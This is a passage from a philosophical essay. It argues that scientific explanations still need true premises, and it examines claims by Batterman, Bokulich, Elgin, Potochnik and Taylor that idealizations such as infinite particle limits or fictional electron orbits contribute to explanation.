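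Some defenders of the truth condition ask for less. Sullivan and Khalifa say that approximate truth suits science better than strict truth, so they change the condition, as Niiniluoto does by requiring truthlikeness, though in this case they could have kept the original. Hempel required the *sentences* of the explanans to be true, whereas Frigg and Nguyen require truth only of what those sentences become after someone has applied the key. If we write out the translated sentences and call them the explanans, R4 again applies unchanged.

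Strevens, Pincock, and Lawler and Sullivan can keep R4, but only because they don't count the false assumptions among the premises that explain. The derivation with point molecules still has false premises, so in Hempel's terms it is a potential explanation of Boyle's law, and none of these defences makes it a true one. A teacher who writes it on the board has given the class a true explanation only if they also learn, from her or somebody else, that real molecules collide all the time and that in a thin gas these collisions hardly affect the pressure.

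## Arguments that false assumptions contribute to explanation

A teacher who derives Boyle's law by falsely assuming that gas molecules never collide with each other could have used true premises, but the false assumption may help her class follow the derivation much sooner. Hardly anyone denies that false assumptions can help in this way, and this is compatible with R4. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a false assumption can be part of the explanation itself, which conflicts with R4.

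### Infinitely many particles

Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, and iron stops being a permanent magnet at about 770. Physicists call such changes phase transitions. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, holds that we can't explain them without an assumption that is false of every kettle and every magnet. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a phase transition, a real system changes discontinuously.
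2. Statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of matter by the behaviour of its particles, yields a discontinuity only for infinitely many particles.
3. Every real system has finitely many.
4. So statistical mechanics can explain phase transitions only by assuming something false.

The second premise is a piece of mathematics. In statistical mechanics, the properties of a system at temperature $T$ all follow from one sum over its possible states,

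$$Z = \sum_i e^{-E_i/kT},$$

where $E_i$ is the energy of state $i$. Each term is positive and varies smoothly, and so does any finite sum of such terms. A graph of any property calculated from it will have no jumps or kinks.

A toy magnet shows what happens as the number of particles grows. Suppose that $N$ atoms in a speck of iron are locked together, so that they all point up or all point down, and let $x$ be the pull of an outside magnetic field on one atom, divided by $kT$. The sum has only two terms, and the average magnetization, as a fraction of its maximum, is

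$$m = \frac{e^{Nx} - e^{-Nx}}{e^{Nx} + e^{-Nx}}.$$

With ten atoms, $m$ reaches 0.99 when $x$ is about 0.26. With $10^{20}$ atoms (about ten milligrams of iron), a field trillions of times weaker than the earth's is enough to bring $m$ to 0.99 at room temperature. But $m$ jumps from −1 to 1 as the field changes direction only if there are infinitely many atoms.

Craig Callender, whose objection Batterman discusses, thinks we take thermodynamics too seriously if we insist that the jump is real. A defender of R4 can treat the jump like Galileo's law and change the explanandum. The new explanandum is that the magnetization reverses over a range of fields too narrow to notice, and the formula for $10^{20}$ atoms implies this.

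Batterman answers that smooth curves are smooth "no matter how sharp they appear". If the change is a real discontinuity, a steep curve misdescribes it. But we couldn't distinguish a jump from a curve this steep by any measurement on the speck of iron, so the evidence doesn't support his first premise in the strict sense he needs. We do observe that water and steam are very different, but two states can be very different even if the change between them is continuous, as with day and night.

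His better case is what happens when a magnet approaches the temperature $T_c$ at which its magnetization disappears. Just below it,

$$m \propto |t|^{\beta}, \qquad t = \frac{T - T_c}{T_c}.$$

A simple theory in which each atom responds only to the average effect of the others gives $\beta = 1/2$, even for infinitely many atoms. The measured value is about 0.325. To calculate it accurately, physicists use renormalization, in which they repeatedly replace blocks of neighbouring atoms with single averaged ones and look for what stays the same. Renormalization also explains why very different materials share the same $\beta$. The calculation relies on an infinite limit, and Batterman argues that we can't correct for this idealization afterwards, unlike that of a frictionless plane, which we can correct by adding a little friction.

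The best reply comes from the philosopher of physics John Norton, who distinguishes approximations, which describe a real system inexactly, from idealizations, which introduce a different, imaginary system. On his view, renormalization needs only approximations, because a statement about a limit is a statement about finite systems. If $m$ approaches some value as $N$ grows, then for any margin we choose, every sufficiently large finite magnet has an $m$ within that margin of the value. Palacios similarly argues that the infinite limits are useful but not indispensable. Physicists can estimate where a finite magnet departs from the formula. A cube of $10^{20}$ atoms does so only when the temperature is within a few hundred-billionths of $T_c$. The claim that the magnet follows the formula outside that range is true of real iron.

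Batterman's other case is a dripping tap. As a drop falls, the neck of water above it thins and breaks. The equations for this treat water as continuous, although it consists of molecules. Close to the break, the neck has the same shape whether the drop came from a tap or from a wave on a lake. In *Idealization and modeling*, Batterman (2008) calls the continuum assumption "explanatorily ineliminable" and argues that a completely detailed account can't give full understanding. That seems right, since a simulation of every molecule in one drop wouldn't tell us why other drops break in the same way.

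But R4 doesn't require detail. The explanans can include the premise that, at scales well above molecular size, neither the molecules nor how the drop started makes much difference to the shape. This is a substantive claim and isn't true of every liquid. When water drips through a much more viscous liquid, the shape of the neck depends on how the drop started.

### Orbits that no electron follows

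A Rydberg atom is an atom that has absorbed almost enough energy to lose an electron, which can then be thousands of times further from the nucleus than usual. Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, quotes Bokulich's description of one as the size of a grain of sand.

Physicists study such atoms by putting them in a strong magnetic field, shining light on them and recording how much they absorb at each energy. *Effect of closed classical orbits on quantum spectra* (Du and Delos 1988) considers measurements near the energy at which the atom loses its electron, at a resolution too coarse to separate the individual energy levels. The absorption is a sum of regular ripples, and each ripple corresponds to a closed orbit, a path on which an electron obeying Newton's laws would leave the nucleus and come back to it.

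The explanation that Du (1987), in *The effect of closed classical orbits on quantum spectra*, gives is about waves:

1. The light sends an electron wave out from the nucleus.
2. Near the nucleus the magnetic field hardly matters. Further out, the wave travels along the paths that Newtonian electrons would take.
3. The field bends some of these paths back to the nucleus, where the returning wave meets the outgoing one.
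4. If the two are in step, the atom absorbs more light, and if they are out of step, it absorbs less. A change in energy shifts one relative to the other, so the absorption rises and falls.

A path that takes time $\tau$ produces ripples with a spacing of

$$\Delta E = \frac{h}{\tau}.$$

In a field of 6 tesla, the simplest closed orbit extends about 120 nanometres and takes about 4 picoseconds, which gives a spacing of about 0.001 electronvolts. Doubling the field halves the time and doubles the spacing. In *Hamiltonian Bifurcation Theory of Closed Orbits in the Diamagnetic Kepler Problem*, Mao and Delos work out how new closed orbits appear as the energy changes. Measurements on hydrogen had already shown the orbits multiplying.

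In *Explanatory Fictions*, Bokulich (2009) argues that closed electron orbits genuinely explain the spectrum of an atom in a magnetic field, even though electrons don't have orbits. She holds that a model explains something if it correctly represents how that thing would change under other conditions and scientists can justify using the model for such cases. The closed orbits meet both requirements, since physicists can use them to work out how a stronger field would change the spectrum.

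Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, argues that people resist the idea that false assumptions contribute to explanation because they take explanations to be the causes themselves, a view Salmon and Craver defend. A fiction can represent a cause even though it can't be one. She also points out that no article on tides in the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* mentions general relativity. If explaining the tides required a correct account of gravity, oceanographers would never have explained them.

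Nguyen (2020), in *Do fictions explain?*, has the best reply. He distinguishes asking why something happens from asking why it depends on the conditions it does. Suppose we ask why the ripples in one experiment are twice as far apart as in another. The answer is that the field was twice as strong and the spacing is proportional to the field. The orbits helped physicists find this out, but they aren't part of the answer.

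Nguyen thinks Bokulich faces a dilemma if we then ask *why* the spacing is proportional to the field. The answer "because the electron gets back sooner" is false if taken literally, since no electron followed the orbit. We can instead reinterpret the orbit as standing for something real, but then the orbit is no longer a fiction.

Du's account makes the reinterpretation easy. The closed orbit lies at the centre of the family of paths along which the wave travels, much as a ray of light marks the path of a light wave. "In a stronger field, the wave gets back sooner" is true to a good approximation and answers the question. Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, finds a related tension in Bokulich's account, since Bokulich wants the fictions to explain independently but also requires a justification for using them. Here the justification comes from what the waves do, and it is hard to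 see what the orbits explain that the waves don't.

### Felicitous falsehoods

Catherine Elgin's argument is about understanding, not explanation, and it covers far more of science. She calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". Scientists use them to understand things and don't intend to replace them later, so she concludes that understanding isn't factive.

Catherine Elgin uses the idea of exemplification to explain how a falsehood can provide understanding. A colour card in a paint shop exemplifies a colour because it has that colour and the shop uses it to refer to that colour. The card is also rectangular, but it doesn't exemplify that shape because the shop doesn't use it to refer to shape. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, quotes Elgin as saying that idealizations work by "exemplifying features they share with the facts". An ideal gas, for example, exemplifies a relation between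 pressure and volume that real gases at low density very nearly share. The description of its molecules can be false as long as it is true enough for the purpose.

Rice accepts nearly all of Elgin's premises but rejects her conclusion. He thinks scientists' understanding consists of truths about what would happen under other conditions, which they can extract from a false model. He also doubts that a model must have a feature in order to draw attention to it.

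The colour card supports Rice more than Elgin, because it is useful only if the paint in the tin is that colour. Once we can state the shared feature, we have a true sentence about the gas that we can use as a premise. Elgin could reply that understanding takes more than having the sentence, and that people may need to picture the ideal gas to see what follows from it. That may well be true, but R4 is about which premises explain, not what people need to grasp them.

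Doyle and colleagues make the case against factive understanding more precise. On their definition, someone who wants to prove it non-factive has to find a proposition that meets three conditions:

- It is false.
- Accepting it provides understanding of something.
- Neither dropping it nor replacing it with something more accurate would provide better understanding.

The last condition excludes Copernicus's circular orbits, which gave some understanding of the planets but less than Kepler's ellipses. Doyle and colleagues think that the assumption of non-interacting molecules meets all three. It makes calculations easier, highlights what is irrelevant, is part of an explanation of the ideal gas law and helps scientists build new models. For example, physicists can treat liquid helium as a gas whose atoms exert no forces on one another, which is far from true. The model predicts a change of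 state a little above 3 kelvin, and at 2.17 kelvin helium does change into a liquid that flows without friction.

A false assumption can help build models and make calculation easier without conflicting with R4. The claim that it is part of an explanation does conflict with R4, and their support for that claim is weaker. They admit that it sounds almost incoherent to say that a house burned down because of faulty wiring but that the wiring wasn't faulty. They suggest that scientists may use "because" differently from other people, but the survey they cite, by Braverman and colleagues, is weak evidence for this.

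Khalifa, one of Doyle's three co-authors, seems to take the opposite view in his 2017 book and in his paper with Sullivan, which treats falsehoods as mere conveniences. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Doyle and colleagues distinguish *accepting* a proposition from *believing* it. A physicist can accept that molecules don't interact, for the sake of a derivation, while believing only that their interactions make little difference. Doyle and colleagues also argue that falsehoods could be valuable merely as a means to true beliefs, which fits well with the paper with Sullivan. The two papers still differ on whether the derivation that includes the interactions gives better understanding. Doyle and colleagues think both derivations give about equally good understanding, whereas Sullivan and Khalifa think the accurate one shows that the falsehood itself contributed nothing.

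### Why idealizations last

In *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), Potochnik wants to shift the burden of proof in the debate over veritism, the view that explanations must be true. She objects that philosophers treat veritism as obvious, to be given up only if idealizations force them to. She thinks it is at least as obvious that scientific explanations regularly fall short of the truth.

She argues that an explanation must be able to make somebody understand. The world is complicated, and people understand it by grasping simple patterns. To depict a pattern, scientists often have to misrepresent the details that obscure it. A false assumption can therefore contribute to an explanation *because* it is false.

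One of her cases is the evolution of cooperation. Suppose two animals meet ten times, and each can help the other at every meeting. If both help, each gains 3 points, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one helps, it gets nothing and the other gains 5. A "reciprocator" helps at the first meeting and then does whatever its partner did last time, while a cheat never helps.

| | Meets a reciprocator | Meets a cheat |
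|---|---|---|
| A reciprocator gets | 30 | 9 |
| A cheat gets | 14 | 10 |

Reciprocators do better on average once they make up more than one in 17 of the population. To conclude that cooperation will spread, biologists also assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success, but animals actually pass on their traits through genes, in a more complicated way.

Potochnik thinks the biologist can't leave inheritance out, because the model needs some assumption about it. She says the false assumption indicates that the animals' actual inheritance system doesn't stop them from fitting the pattern. If biologists included the real genetics, they would get an account of one species but miss what bacteria and governments have in common.

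But the claim that inheritance doesn't interfere is itself true or false, and it would be false of the sickle-cell gene. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the gene do best, because it protects them against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. If traits spread in proportion to success, everyone there would end up with one copy. That can't happen, because when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children get two and another quarter get none.

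The explanation of cooperation therefore needs a true premise, such as the claim that helping becomes more common when helpers leave more offspring, however the animals inherit the behavior. This premise applies to many species. Potochnik is right that detail can hide a pattern, but a general statement can leave out the detail without being false.

She also cites three facts about science that she thinks veritism leaves unexplained. One is that scientists keep using idealized explanations when they have more accurate ones. She asks why they don't remove the idealizations if truth is the aim. But R4 requires only a minimum of truth, not as much as possible. Scientists have good reason to keep the ideal gas law if it is easier to use and accurate enough for the question, and that is a reason to think the falsehood helps.

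Another argument is that science often has several accounts of the same phenomenon. Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims* gives the example of a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises because the gas gets hotter, and the gas gets hotter because the car's windows let sunlight in but trap much of the heat. Both accounts can be true, so having two doesn't require either to contain a falsehood.

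The third argument is that explanations reflect the interests of the people who give them. After a wildfire in North America, mountain bluebirds settle in the burnt area, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later push them out. One biologist may ask why western bluebirds are so aggressive, and another may ask why only some of them move in. Their interests determine which question they ask and what they can ignore, but not which answers are true.

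We should expect all three facts if falsehoods help people explain things. Showing that a falsehood is part of the explanation itself would require a case in which no true premise could replace it, and these facts don't provide one. Potochnik doesn't claim to have refuted veritism. She says that explanations still need an accuracy requirement, and asks veritists to show why it is worth playing down what idealizations contribute. One answer is that people need to know which parts of an explanation to believe. A student who learns an explanation of Boyle's law that assumes molecules never collide, and believes that assumption, will expect the smell of perfume to cross a room almost instantly.

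### Explanations whose false parts nobody can identify

Everyone in these disputes agrees about which assumptions are false. Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, points out that cognitive science has no such agreement. Psychologists and neuroscientists constantly explain behaviour by mental representations, which are states of the mind or brain that stand for things in the world. Some philosophers think these representations exist, and others regard them as an idealization. Another example is the theory that people reason by updating degrees of belief according to the laws of probability. Most researchers agree that this theory idealizes something, but they disagree about whether the degrees of belief are part of the idealization.

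Taylor argues that we therefore can't tell whether true or false claims provide the understanding. He proposes *afactivism*, on which an explanation in cognitive science provides understanding if and only if scientists accept it, whether or not it is true. He means this to hold only until researchers agree on what they have idealized, and he doesn't extend it to physics.

His evidence supports the weaker conclusion that if we don't know which parts of an explanation are true, we may not know whether it gives us understanding. It doesn't follow that truth makes no difference to understanding. Similarly, someone who can't see whether the bird in the bushes is a cactus wren shouldn't conclude that acceptance by enough birdwatchers would make it one.

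Acceptance also looks like the wrong test. In the early nineteenth century, many educated people accepted phrenology, which claimed to explain a person's character by the shape of the skull. Taylor can reply that acceptance must be rational and serve a purpose, such as prediction or control, and that phrenology predicted badly. But then acceptance alone is not enough, and his view comes close to de Regt and Gijsbers's test of effectiveness.

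### What rules out other falsehoods

These philosophers all limit which false assumptions can contribute to an explanation. Bokulich and Rice both require a model to give true information about what would happen under other conditions. This excludes an orbit theory that predicts the wrong spacing for a stronger field. They therefore also require truth, but in what people can infer from the model rather than in its description of electrons.

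Potochnik requires the phenomenon to fit the pattern, and any departure from the truth to be insignificant, given the assumption's role and the purpose of the account. Her example is the assumption that a population is infinitely large, which lets biologists ignore genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. If half the gene copies in a population are of one type, chance typically shifts that share by about 0.04 percentage points in a generation of a million animals, and by about 11 points in a generation of ten. A biologist studying natural selection can therefore treat the larger population as infinite but not the smaller one, while a biologist studying drift can't treat either as infinite. Whether the assumption is acceptable depends on both the size of the population and what the biologist wants to know.

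Taylor relies on purposes alone, which rule out far fewer false assumptions. Suppose a commuter reaches the platform at 8:14 every morning and believes that her arrival makes the 8:15 train come. Her belief serves the purpose of catching the train as well as the timetable does, but it fails the test that Bokulich and Rice set, because the train would still come if she stayed at home.
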